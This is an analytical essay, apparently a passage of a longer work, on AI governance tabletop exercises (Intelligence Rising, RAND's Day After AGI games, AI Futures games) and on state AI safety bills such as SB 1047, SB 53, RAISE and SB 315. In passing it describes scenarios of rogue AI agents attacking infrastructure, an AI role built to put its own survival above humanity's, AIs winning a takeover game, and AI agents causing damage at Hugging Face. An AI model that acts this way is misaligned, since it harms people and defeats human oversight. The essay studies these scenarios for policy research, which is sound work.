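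Almost every game had at least one team that championed AI safety, sometimes starting mid-game as players began to see the danger. This often helped, but it didn't guarantee a good ending. The facilitators add that these teams may have been expressing a player's own opinions or seeking soft power.

At the end of almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team that was about to deploy radically transformative AI the option to wait, but no team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. Some groups of players agreed to pause development earlier, before anyone had reached the top of the technology tree. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that these pauses often prevented a catastrophe, though they suspect that the pauses were less realistic.

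A simple calculation, which is not from the study, shows how a team could understand the danger and still deploy. Suppose a rival will deploy whether or not the team does, and let s be the chance that any one system is safe. To the team, a catastrophe is worth 0, a safe ending in which both teams have the technology is worth 1, and a safe ending in which only the rival has it is worth v.

- If the team waits, only the rival's system has to be safe, so the expected value is s × v.
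- If the team also deploys, both systems have to be safe, so the expected value is s².

Deploying is better for the team whenever v is smaller than s. If s is 80%, the team should wait only if it thinks the rival's victory would be at least four-fifths as good as a shared one. Scientists can lower the team's estimate of s by explaining the risk, and a team that could tolerate its rival's victory may then decide to wait. But if the team thinks losing the race would be as bad as a catastrophe, v is zero. As long as it also believes the rival won't wait, warnings about safety can't change its decision, because it will deploy however small s becomes.

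The facilitators came to a similar view by watching the games. They think an agreement guaranteeing each state's autonomy is often necessary for a good outcome, because a state that fears domination may attack to prevent its rival from deploying. The side in second place did attack in quite a few games. A guarantee that a state would trust raises v in the calculation above.

Avin and colleagues had instructed participants to pursue the goals of their roles, so an AI safety researcher playing Alphabet's chief executive may instead have deployed because she thought a real chief executive would. If so, the games show what informed people expect companies to do, and those expectations may be wrong. The briefing also told players how to win, and a bad ending had no real consequences. On either reading, ignorance of the risk is a weak explanation, because these players knew about it and deployed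 anyway.

### Slow governments and broken agreements

Government teams mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Global stability typically fell from 7 out of 10 at the start to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because nobody had dealt with the effects of new AI products or because the United States and China had worked against each other. Some government players still focused on misinformation and data governance even when companies were close to radically transformative AI or were automating jobs on a large scale. They rarely prioritized auditing the companies. AI decided an American presidential election in only a few games, and only near the end of those games.

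In some games, governments took strong measures on AI safety in the first turns and then moved on to other goals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought that real governments might do the same after the burst of interest that followed ChatGPT, and might return to AI safety only after a "warning shot". Congress became more alarmed in 2026 after the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation. This one case fits their guess but is weak evidence for it.

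Agreements to slow development or share it were rare. When the teams made one, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one with a lot of research capacity chose to cheat. The facilitator made cheating easier or harder depending on how much effort the players had put into verification. A change of president could also end an agreement. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), Gruetzemacher said the race conditions were "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". In the games, the disruptive change was usually from a Democratic to a Republican president. But he and his colleagues concede that even American players were not good at switching quickly between playing presidents of different parties, so this pattern may reflect how the players pictured Republicans.

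These results about governments are weaker evidence than the refusal to delay deployment, because the designers built some of them into the game. They designed it so that companies would race ahead and create problems for states unless governments acted in advance. They also made technology advance faster than they thought most likely, which left governments less time, though they report that real progress turned out to be surprisingly close to the game's. One listed trend is that full nationalisation of AI companies was acceptable in China but not in the West. Yet the facilitators required an American team that tried it to pass extra checks, which represented opposition in Congress or the courts. That difference therefore reflects the facilitators' view of American politics, which may be right, rather than something the players discovered. By contrast, every team that was offered a delay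 could choose to accept it.

### More than information or lobbying

The facilitators concluded that changing how companies and governments handle AI "requires more than just providing information or engaging in lobbying efforts". They think the incentives have to change. They also think it is important to reach the most powerful actors, and that finding out what influences those actors is perhaps the most important task.

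This conclusion is less severe than Burja and Lerangis's claim that only decision-makers reliably affect decisions, because it still gives outsiders a role, which is to study what moves a chief executive or a president and then try to change it. It is closer to the weak thesis that Langosco accepts, that people need a good understanding of the institution they hope to influence.

The way players' opinions changed gives some support for this. Players tended to worry first about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and then about catastrophic risks as the game advanced, especially in games played before ChatGPT came out. The facilitators were surprised by how much a session could change people's beliefs about AI. These are impressions from conversations during and just after play, and the researchers were still studying the effect properly with surveys and interviews. If they are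 right, players often learned more about the danger as the game went on, but this did not make any team wait at the end.

But the 43 games did not compare lobbying with a change in incentives. No team represented outside lobbyists, so nobody could observe how well they would do. Lobbying and incentives are also harder to separate in real life than the facilitators' conclusion suggests. Incentives change when, for example, a legislature makes companies liable for the damage their models cause, or when two governments sign a treaty that inspectors can enforce. Someone has to persuade the legislators and governments first, usually through information and lobbying. The facilitators' conclusion does affect the content of that lobbying. A scientist who has an hour with a senator might do more good by arguing for a liability rule than by explaining the danger again.

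The paper recommends that governments consider whether strict regulation might be necessary before there is a scientific consensus or compelling evidence of harm, which is precautionary policy. It also recommends binding agreements with technical verification, government AI offices with enough technical staff to form a view independently of company lobbyists, and early study of nationalisation as a last resort.

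### Who designed it and who played

The three facilitators helped design the game, ruled on its outcomes, interpreted what they saw and co-wrote the study. They acknowledge that this let them steer the stories, deliberately or not. They also passed lessons to one another between games, so their judgements are not independent, and they describe themselves as similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They say the game is meant both to explore possible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks. Their observations may still be accurate, but a team that doubted the risks might have written different rules and remembered different episodes.

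The players came from a narrow circle too. Groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth, and participants tended to be young, educated, affluent and from Europe or North America. Britain hosted 21 of the games. Four games were for AI companies. The study's breakdown of clients has no category for governments, though it lists three games under "other". Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like to bring the game to people in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration. By June 2026, SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) had announced a session with experts from Google DeepMind and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now runs Intelligence Rising, would join them to present another game, Science 2030.

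The company teams played technology giants. Start-ups appeared only as outside shocks, although start-ups such as OpenAI were by then developing some of the best models. The games therefore did not show how a smaller company founded out of worry about AI might behave.

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which brought recent research on policies for governing frontier AI into the game, and they excluded every game that used it from the study. That kept the 43 games comparable, but the finding about slow and unimaginative governments therefore comes only from games in which players had to invent their policies during the session. The later games could test how much that mattered. If government teams act sooner when they have the tree, outside experts can influence policy by preparing proposals, even when they take no part in the decisions. If the teams are just as slow, a shortage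 of ideas probably didn't cause the delay.

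## Other exercises, and what a simulation can prove

Intelligence Rising had no team of scientists, so its 43 games could not show what scientists would do if they had a part in the decisions. Few other exercises give scientists a role of their own. More often, experts brief the players, help write the scenario or play politicians, and nobody plays a scientist who wants a policy and has to persuade others to support it.

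### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, runs a series of "Day After AGI" exercises. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a disputed term, often taken to mean AI that matches humans at every intellectual task. Girven, one of the researchers, says the team had played nine scenarios a total of 52 times by October 2025. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of sessions.

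*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises in which 10 to 16 people meet for two hours without preparing. They usually play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert, whose role is to supply facts rather than argue for a policy, briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and answers their questions. The participants then debate what to recommend to the president. In a second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse.

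RAND ran its Robot Insurgency game four times in 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. Players wanted to prepare for a confrontation around Taiwan if China was behind the attack, but they wanted China's help to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI, and they could hardly do both. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, so the games often recorded what analysts think a cabinet would do.

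*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports the most encouraging result for risk-focused scientists. In six sessions, players heard that China was spending $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it and wanted government help. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended hindering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Beliefs about the danger therefore seem to affect the advice people give once they are on the committee. But nobody assigned these beliefs at random, and the cautious players may have been more willing to deal with China for other reasons. All the players were also only making recommendations, which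 a real president could ignore.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises whose 119 players included senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. The players faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to create. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. The main findings are for the players as one group, so they do not show whether the experts changed anyone else's recommendation.

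RAND also invited people from business and civil society. Its *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. Players repeatedly worried that a few AI companies could resist oversight and capture the political process. They found no easy answer to competition with China, because America could face unrest at home if it adopted AI quickly and lose its position if it moved slowly. RAND recommends that governments learn to evaluate frontier AI themselves instead of relying on what companies report.

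In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) draw on five exercises, interviews and earlier research to argue that people outside government have some means of pressure. Large customers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of doing business. An insurer that refuses to cover a developer imposes a cost on it, which is closer to power in Bachrach and Baratz's sense than anything a professor can do by testifying. Professional bodies and community organisations have less forceful roles, such as giving the public credible information about AI. The exercises did not test whether these real-world proposals would restrain a company.

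### European officials and a model they could not check

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks, and the government had funded the model's developer. Acting against the company would have meant admitting a failure and suffering political damage. The ministers had no trustworthy way to assess the model independently, so they depended on the developer's account of the risks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, and the ministers lost their leverage over FlowGPT.

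Nobody played a scientist, but scientists helped decide what the ministers would face. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the British government's AI Security Institute and with Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. They based the exercises on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, whose expert panel Bengio chairs. This counts as framing on the five-step scale, and it reached dozens of senior officials. The officials concluded that governments need their own technical capacity to evaluate AI, which Bengio has long asked for. But their conclusion is not surprising, because the scenario had left them without that capacity.

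### The AI Futures games

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind a forecast called *AI 2027*, does give the safety community a part in its games. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes a session with about a dozen players. One played an American president, another his chief of staff, and one man played the whole AI safety ecosystem. Adler played the AI. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and the AI grew more capable at the pace of the forecast, in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. Dice determined the AI's values, and Adler rolled an AI that would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good.

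One participant has compared two other games. In one, an American president who takes the danger very seriously leads an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans win easily. In the other, China's leaders are alarmed and competent, but the American government and the leading company are not, and the AIs win easily. China had little to bargain with because the United States had more computing power and influence.

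Which government is worried seems to matter a great deal. But there were only two games, and the second began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. One experienced player also thought China could have been bolder. More importantly for scientists, nobody in either game had to persuade the president or China's leaders that AI was dangerous, because the designers had written the worry into the role. The safety community had a player in the second game, but that player, like those for the companies and Europe, was supposed to act roughly as the real group would.

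None of these accounts, from RAND or the AI Futures games, identifies a decision that a scientist's advice changed. The advice may have had no effect, or nobody may have been tracking it.

### A race with only companies in it

One simulation uses language models instead of people. Four of them play their own developers: Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind, and a DeepSeek model plays DeepSeek. Each turn represents a year, and each company may make two moves from a list of seven, such as buying computing power, lobbying its government or weakening a competitor. The United States and China have resources and values but make no moves. Panels of three language models check the companies' moves, adjust the governments' values and score the results.

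The builders ran dozens of games, each covering three years. The companies tended to become more open when the schedule of events included a breakthrough in alignment, and to build up their resources when it included partial nationalisation. They also showed more restraint when the scoring gave more weight to good behaviour, and acquired more when it gave more weight to resources.

This simulated world has no scientists, and the alignment breakthrough happens on a scheduled date. One of the seven moves is to publish a narrative, which can shift any company's values by up to 5 points on a 100-point scale, but only companies can make it. Suppose the builders added a team of scientists and gave it this move. Over three turns the team could lower a company's tolerance for risk by up to 15 points, and an observer might conclude that scientists have moderate influence. If the limit were 0 points,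 scientists would look powerless, and if it were 30, they would seem to control the industry. In each case the observer's conclusion would come from a limit that the builders had chosen.

### Rules, players and facilitators

The same problem affects games with human players, though it is harder to see. Part of any result comes from the rules, which determine who can act, what they know and what their moves can achieve. The rest comes from the players' choices and the facilitator's rulings on what those choices bring about. The table gives a rough judgement of which of the three mattered most for some of the results.

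| Result | Main source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| European ministers relied on the developer's account of risk | Rules | The scenario gave them no reliable alternative |
| Two Moonshots players split over racing China or dealing with it | Players | Both courses were open to everyone |
| Humans won when the American president feared AI | Rules, then players | The fear came with the role, but players had to negotiate the pause |
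| Think tanks achieved little in the early free-form version of Intelligence Rising | Facilitator | The facilitator judged what a report could achieve |
| No team in Intelligence Rising delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns | Players | The facilitator offered almost every such team the chance to wait |

If scientists lose a game because they have no effective moves, the result shows only that the game's designers think scientists lack power. The designers may well be right, since real scientists have no vote in cabinet either. But the evidence for that is whatever the designers knew about real governments, and playing the game adds nothing to it. Designers can also easily change the list of roles. *AGI × Animals Wargame*, an adaptation of the AI 2027 game for animal campaigners, adds parts for advocates, funders and the media.

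Facilitators have the most discretion when players can try anything. One participant in an AI Futures game complained that the facilitator had time only for quick, improvised rulings on players' more creative strategies. RAND avoids much of this improvisation by writing both turns in advance, but the second crisis then happens more or less regardless of what the players recommended in the first. A cabinet secretary in these games therefore has no more power over events than the expert who briefs her, and researchers can compare only what people recommend.

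RAND's exercises also begin after something has gone wrong, because Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises. They think AGI's effects are too uncertain for governments to deal with in advance. That forecast may be sound, but starting with a crisis leaves little room for precautionary policy, although some sessions end with the question of what could have prevented the crisis. The choice of crisis also affects how the exercises present public fear of AI, which scientists hope will produce regulation. In the seven sessions covered by RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China exploits Americans' grievances about lost jobs and AI safety, which makes public fear appear as a weakness an enemy can use.

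### A proposed experiment

An experiment could separate the effects of rules, players and facilitators. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

A committee of ten officials has to decide whether a company may release a new AI model now or must wait six months. The safety tests are ambiguous, and every committee receives the same written summary of them. The organisers randomly assign each committee to one of three versions:

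- **Scientists absent.** An adviser on trade attends and may speak, but has no vote.
- **Scientists advisory.** A scientist takes the trade adviser's seat, with the same speaking time and no vote.
- **Scientists with a veto.** The scientist may also block the release, though the committee can vote to abolish the veto.

The trade adviser is there because adding any adviser might make a committee more hesitant. Several scientists, including some who think the model is safe, should play the scientist's part, so that the result doesn't depend on one persuasive person. Each facilitator should run all three versions from the same script. People who don't know the purpose of the study should score the records.

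The organisers would choose the outcome measures before the first session. The main measure would be whether the committee delays the release. Others would be how each official's private opinion changes during the discussion, whether the committee attaches binding conditions, and whether anyone tries to get around the decision. If p₁ is the share of committees that delay with a scientist advising and p₂ is the share that delay without one, then p₁ − p₂ estimates Dahl's M for scientific advice.

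A high rate of delay in the veto version would prove little, because the rules let the scientist impose a delay. The more revealing results would be whether the scientist uses the veto, whether officials make concessions to avoid it, and how often they abolish it.

Suppose 20% of committees delay without a scientist and 50% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the organisers would need about 40 committees for each version, or 120 sessions in all. An organisation that has already run hundreds could manage that, though finding 1,200 real officials would be much harder. If the scientist raised the share only from 20% to 35%, each version would need about 140 committees. Language models could play thousands of sessions cheaply, but the results would need to be checked against people in the same scenario before they could count as evidence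 about people.

Even a clear result would apply only to advice given in a room over a couple of hours. It would not cover elections, donations, lobbying, or ideas that take years to spread.

### What exercises are good for

Girven writes that RAND's goal is "not prediction but preparedness". Validity is a much less serious problem for that purpose, because one session can reveal that a plan fails, provided the cause also exists outside the game. But a game whose rules give scientists nothing to do can't show that they are powerless, however many times it is run.

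Players in Robot Insurgency considered shutting down the machines at risk, then realised that they did not know which ones were vulnerable or whether the government could shut them down. Officials in the European sessions had no agreed threshold for calling the cyberattacks a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six RAND sessions in which players were strikingly willing to escalate against China, even though they could not be sure who had attacked them.

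Exercises also let officials face a decision before they have to make it for real. In *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), an exercise the Institute for Security and Technology held in April 2025, participants played American agencies and the Chinese government during a possible loss of control at an AI company. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such a situation. He doubted anyone could write a comprehensive one but thought the workshop was a valuable place to start. Officials who have had to respond without a plan in an exercise may be more interested in a scientist's draft plan than officials who have only read a warning.

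Exercises may teach officials whatever the designers already believe. Donors to the work behind Robot Insurgency include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, though RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. Players who have just spent two hours fighting a rogue AI will naturally want more staff who understand AI. Researchers would have to follow them back to work to learn whether they still want those staff a year later, when they have to find the money in a ministry's budget.

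## What happens to AI safety bills in the American states

Legislatures test scientists' influence harder than any exercise does, because legislators must win elections and keep employers in the state. Since 2024, lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois have passed a series of similar AI safety bills, so it is possible to follow one demand, such as outside audits, from bill to bill and see who removed or restored it.

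### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. Groups focused on AI risk were involved early. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside organisations that propose and campaign for it. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by his office, lists the political arm of the Center for AI Safety as one of the bill's three sponsors.

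The version that both houses passed, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers had duties at each stage:

- Before training a model, they had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that a third party could check.
- Before using or releasing it, they had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm" and record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. If the risk was unreasonable, they could not use or release the model.
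- After that, they had to hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and have a senior officer sign a yearly statement of compliance.

Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from actions by a model that would be a serious crime if a human did them. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million.

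The bill would also have given scientists a little policy power. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve regulations updating which models the law covered. One seat was for an AI safety expert and two for academics with expertise in AI, though the appointees might not have agreed with Hinton.

### Scientists for and against

On 7 August 2024 Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and the leaders of both houses of the legislature. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, they called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They reassured lawmakers that it had no licensing regime, that companies would assess their own risks, and that developers would not be strictly liable for a catastrophe. Yet the year before, Bengio and Hinton had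 argued in *Managing extreme AI risks* that governments should be ready to license the most capable systems. They may have asked for what they thought the legislature would accept, which would be an example of Bachrach and Baratz's rule of anticipated reactions. They probably still favoured licensing, since the letter describes the bill as a first step.

More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies also supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). In a statement quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), they said it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm.

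Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose collection of labelled images helped start the boom in neural networks, opposed the bill. She feared it would harm university researchers and anyone who builds on openly published models. Bengio (2024) replied that the bill's compliance requirements were light. LeCun and Andrew Ng, another prominent Stanford researcher, also opposed the bill, arguing that governments should regulate applications of AI instead of the underlying technology. Business groups and others made much the same argument. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a coalition complained that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse".

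The disagreement is about where the danger comes from. If a model does harm only when people misuse it, the law can punish those people and leave developers alone. But if a model can do serious damage while pursuing an ordinary goal, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face two years later, there may be no misuser to punish. Developers also cannot recall a model once they have published it for anyone to download, so a rule that applies only after release may come too late. Li's worry about researchers is harder to assess. The $100 million threshold excluded almost every university, but academics who rely on models from large companies would have suffered if those companies had stopped publishing them.

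### A milder bill still meets opposition

Wiener amended the bill several times. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* reports that the June amendments limited it to very large models and eased the shutdown requirement for open-source developers. In August he dropped a proposed agency, the Frontier Model Division, and the threat of perjury charges, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. A developer that had taken sensible precautions could then defend itself even if a disaster followed.

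Many of these changes came from Anthropic. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* quotes Wiener saying he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from the company, though not all it wanted. Consumer Watchdog reported that the attorney general could no longer sue for negligence before a catastrophe. The final text was a little stronger than this suggests, because it allowed penalties for an imminent threat to public safety and let the attorney general ask a court to stop a violation.

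Some late changes made the bill stricter. According to the versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 1047*, lawmakers moved the first audits up from 2028 to 2026. They also extended the ban on unreasonably risky models from public and commercial use to almost any use apart from training and testing, so a company could not have avoided the ban by keeping a dangerous model for its own researchers.

The Senate had passed an earlier version in May. The Assembly passed the bill in August, by 49 votes to 15 according to Wiener's office, although FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists 48 in favour. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener) reports that the Senate then approved the amended bill by 29 to 9. The industry kept lobbying against the bill despite Wiener's concessions, and *California's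 governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes that lobbying as intense.

OpenAI came out against the bill in August. Wiener answered that the company had not criticised a single provision (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill, which made doing so easier to defend within his own party. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker, thanking lawmakers for the amendments but still objecting to the bill's basic approach.

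### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and gave three main reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). First, he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. Second, he objected that the bill would apply strict standards to large models even for basic tasks, because it took no account of whether a model was used to make critical decisions or handle sensitive data. Third, he wanted a law based on evidence of how AI was developing.

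Of the first two reasons, one implies that the bill covered too few models and the other that it covered too many uses. Both can be true, but a law that met both objections would look very different from SB 1047, and Newsom did not ask for one a year later. SB 53, which he signed then, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so his objection to a computing threshold was probably not the deciding reason for his veto. SB 53 left out SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut models down, its ban on risky releases and its larger penalties.

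Newsom also mentioned, near the top of his message, that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. In their letter, the scientists had tried to address the fear of losing them by pointing out that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, so a company could not escape it by moving its headquarters to Texas. This is a good reply to a threat to leave because of the law, but it is less reassuring to a governor who worries that a company that feels unwelcome will build its next office elsewhere.

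Scientific support for the bill did not prevent Newsom's veto, but it did affect how he explained it. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. On the five-step scale, risk-focused scientists had reached step 2 with Newsom, but his veto kept them from step 4. The legislature could have overridden the veto with two-thirds of each house, but the bill's 48 or 49 votes in the Assembly fell short of the 54 needed.

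### What came back

Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on what California should do instead. Li, a prominent scientific opponent of SB 1047, was one of the group's leaders and so helped shape the bill's successor, SB 53. Risk-focused scientists still gained something, because the group recommended requiring companies to publish information about their systems. According to *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*, Wiener's office said the group's report heavily influenced SB 53. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, published by Wiener's office, also presents the bill as carrying out the group's recommendations.

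Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The law requires large developers to protect whistleblowers and publish how they manage catastrophic risk (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). Companies and members of the public can report safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and a state department will recommend updates to the law every year (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). The law does not prohibit developers from releasing models they consider dangerous.

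New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course within a single bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum penalties by 90% and made the act similar to SB 53.

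In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, which is modelled largely on the other two laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The important difference is that developers must have an independent third party audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York had initially passed something similar, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

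California returned to auditing later in 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Hinton, Bengio and Russell had backed an early draft of SB 813 in a letter published by the bill's sponsor, Fathom (2025). That draft offered some legal protection to companies that volunteered for outside assessment. The final law still leaves participation voluntary. It sets up independent verification organisations, which a California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis likens to "super-auditors" because they can judge whether a company does more than the legal minimum. Trade associations opposed even this voluntary scheme. AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

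| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act as passed (New York, 2025) | RAISE Act as amended | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | SB 813 and AB 1405 (California, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100m in computing | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500m in revenue | Developers that spent over $100m on computing to train frontier models | Much as SB 53 | Much as SB 53 | Developers that volunteer, and AI auditors |
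| Testing before release | Required, with no release at unreasonable risk | Developers publish their own risk assessments | Required, with no release at unreasonable risk | Much as SB 53 | Much as SB 53 | Voluntary outside assessment |
| Shutdown duty | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Outside audit | Yearly | No | Similar to Illinois's | No | Yearly | Voluntary |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | None |
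| Liability | Duty of reasonable care, with damages available to the state | Civil penalties only | Civil penalties only | Civil penalties only | Civil penalties only | No penalty for staying out |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1m per violation | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | No penalty for staying out |
| Date of effect | None | 1 January 2026 | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | 1 January 2027 (SB 813) |

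The duties that survived throughout mostly require companies to disclose information, through published frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers. The precautionary shutdown duty and release ban, which could have stopped a company from using a model, disappeared and have not returned. Hinton had said that California needed "legislation with real teeth". Illinois requires a company to hire an auditor only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than one day's revenue for such a company.

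Audits were dropped and later restored, but they now cover less. Under SB 1047, the auditor would have checked whether a company met all its duties, including the duty not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. According to the NYU centre, auditors in Illinois check whether companies follow their own standards. A careless company could therefore pass by setting itself undemanding standards.

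### Who could stop a bill, and why they did

Legislatures passed both release bans, but the governors rejected them. One reason may be that legislators can vote for a popular safety bill and leave the governor to deal with the companies. If some of them expected a veto, fewer wanted SB 1047 to become law than voted for it. A governor also gets much of the blame if employers leave. The fear of losing companies would help explain why Illinois, which has few frontier developers, went furthest on audits. It explains New York less well, because Hochul asked for a weaker law even though most frontier developers are based elsewhere.

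OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, but two years later both it and Anthropic publicly supported Illinois's SB 315. By then California already required them to publish safety frameworks, so a similar law required little more of them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws now amount to a national standard in practice. That weakens the industry complaint that every state would impose different rules. It may also have made Illinois's audit requirement easier to accept, since it added one new duty to familiar ones. The Illinois House passed the bill 110 to 0 in May, before the Hugging Face break-in, so that incident cannot explain the vote.

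Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favours light regulation, started in August 2025, after the first bills. Super PACs are American political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, which examined federal filings, reported that the network's donors gave $125 million. They included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The network wants a single set of national rules that would override state laws, an aim that Congress and the president also took up. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC* (2026) reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state contests through two committees of its own.

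Supporters of regulation set up a rival network, Public First. Scripps News reports that its nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the use of its donations in elections. Risk-focused scientists therefore had a wealthy ally in Anthropic, which also sells frontier AI.

The clearest attempt to punish a legislator was in New York City, where Assemblymember Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge counts $21.3 million from both sides, more than two-fifths of what the networks spent on all the primaries. Bores lost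 even though his side had more money in the race, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

It is hard to tell how many other legislators were frightened. By Bachrach and Baratz's test, a credible threat to spend millions against someone is power even if nobody carries it out, and its effect would mainly be to keep legislators from introducing bills. Pritzker, at least, signed SB 315 within weeks of Bores's defeat. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and in November most Republicans supported by either network lost. But his was a sweeping judgement on one election, in which public anger about data centres hurt the industry. The sums also cover federal election spending, so they are little guide to private lobbying in state capitals, where a company can ask a governor's staff for changes without buying advertisements.

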